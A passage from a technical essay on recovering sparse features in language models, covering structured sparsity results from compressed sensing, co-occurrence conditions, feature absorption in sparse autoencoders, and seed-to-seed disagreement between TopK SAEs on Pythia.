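These savings require a recovery method built to use the pattern, which basis pursuit and standard SAEs are not. The calculation also assumes a known dictionary. If the dictionary were unknown, atoms that always fire in blocks with fixed proportions would be impossible to separate. Researchers would also have to learn the tree of features along with the features, as hierarchical SAEs attempt to do.

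Structure can also help without a special recovery method if the measurements suit the supports. In *Compressed sensing with structured sparsity and structured acquisition*, Boyer, Bigot and Weiss (2016) prove a guarantee for ordinary ℓ1 minimisation that depends on which atoms are active as well as on how many. Instead of coherence, which measures the worst overlap anywhere, the guarantee uses a quantity calculated for the actual support. They apply it to magnetic resonance imaging, where the scanner measures groups of frequencies along lines. They reconstruct a detailed image from 13% of the possible measurements, arranged in horizontal lines, which standard theory can't explain because it ignores the structure of the image.

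Boyer and colleagues fix the support first and then draw the measurements at random, from a distribution an engineer can adapt to typical images. Nobody chooses a language model's dictionary this way. Training could have a similar effect by keeping apart the atoms that often fire together, but bag-of-words experiments by Prieto and colleagues showed that it can also push such atoms closer together, especially when dimensions are scarce.

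### When a condition fails

Most of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a theorem may not apply even though recovery succeeds. The limit of 1/√K on co-occurrence is an example. Suppose someone told us which activations contain a₁, and we estimated its direction by averaging them. If all active coefficients are equal, the other features add an error whose squared length, relative to a₁'s contribution, is at most

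(S − 1)ρ + (S − 1)²μ,

where ρ is the largest co-occurrence and μ is the coherence. For a fixed S, both only need to be small, and ρ does not have to fall as K grows. With three active features, perpendicular atoms and the co-occurrence of 0.02 from the sports example, the estimate would have a cosine of at least 0.98 with the true atom. Yet for K = 16,384, this co-occurrence is two and a half times the theorem's limit. An SAE doesn't know in advance which activations contain a₁, so it may need a stricter condition, but the activations clearly contain the necessary information.

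Choi and colleagues' synthetic data violate the conditions much more severely. In their hardest setting, six atoms fire on every activation, so their co-occurrence with every other atom is 1, over 100 times the limit of 1/√K. The richness condition also fails, because any two activations share these six atoms. ConSDL still recovered the dictionary almost perfectly.

A limit on absorption may explain this. An always-active feature is the parent of every other feature, so any of them could absorb part of it. But with non-negative codes and exact reconstruction, the amounts they absorb on one activation can't add up to more than the parent's strength. If more than 50 other features are active at similar strengths, each can absorb only about 2% of the parent on average, which hardly changes the absorbing feature's direction. If a dog feature usually fires with a single breed feature, that breed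 feature could absorb all of it.

Other failures make recovery impossible, as when two features always fire together with equal strength. A strict hierarchy is an intermediate case, because a different training objective, such as that of Matryoshka SAEs, may still favour the right direction for the child feature.

Showing that recovery has failed takes direct evidence, and the two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds provide some. They share only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. If matched latents represent the same feature, the two SAEs together make at least 34 errors (false firings plus misses) on such a token, whatever the true support is.
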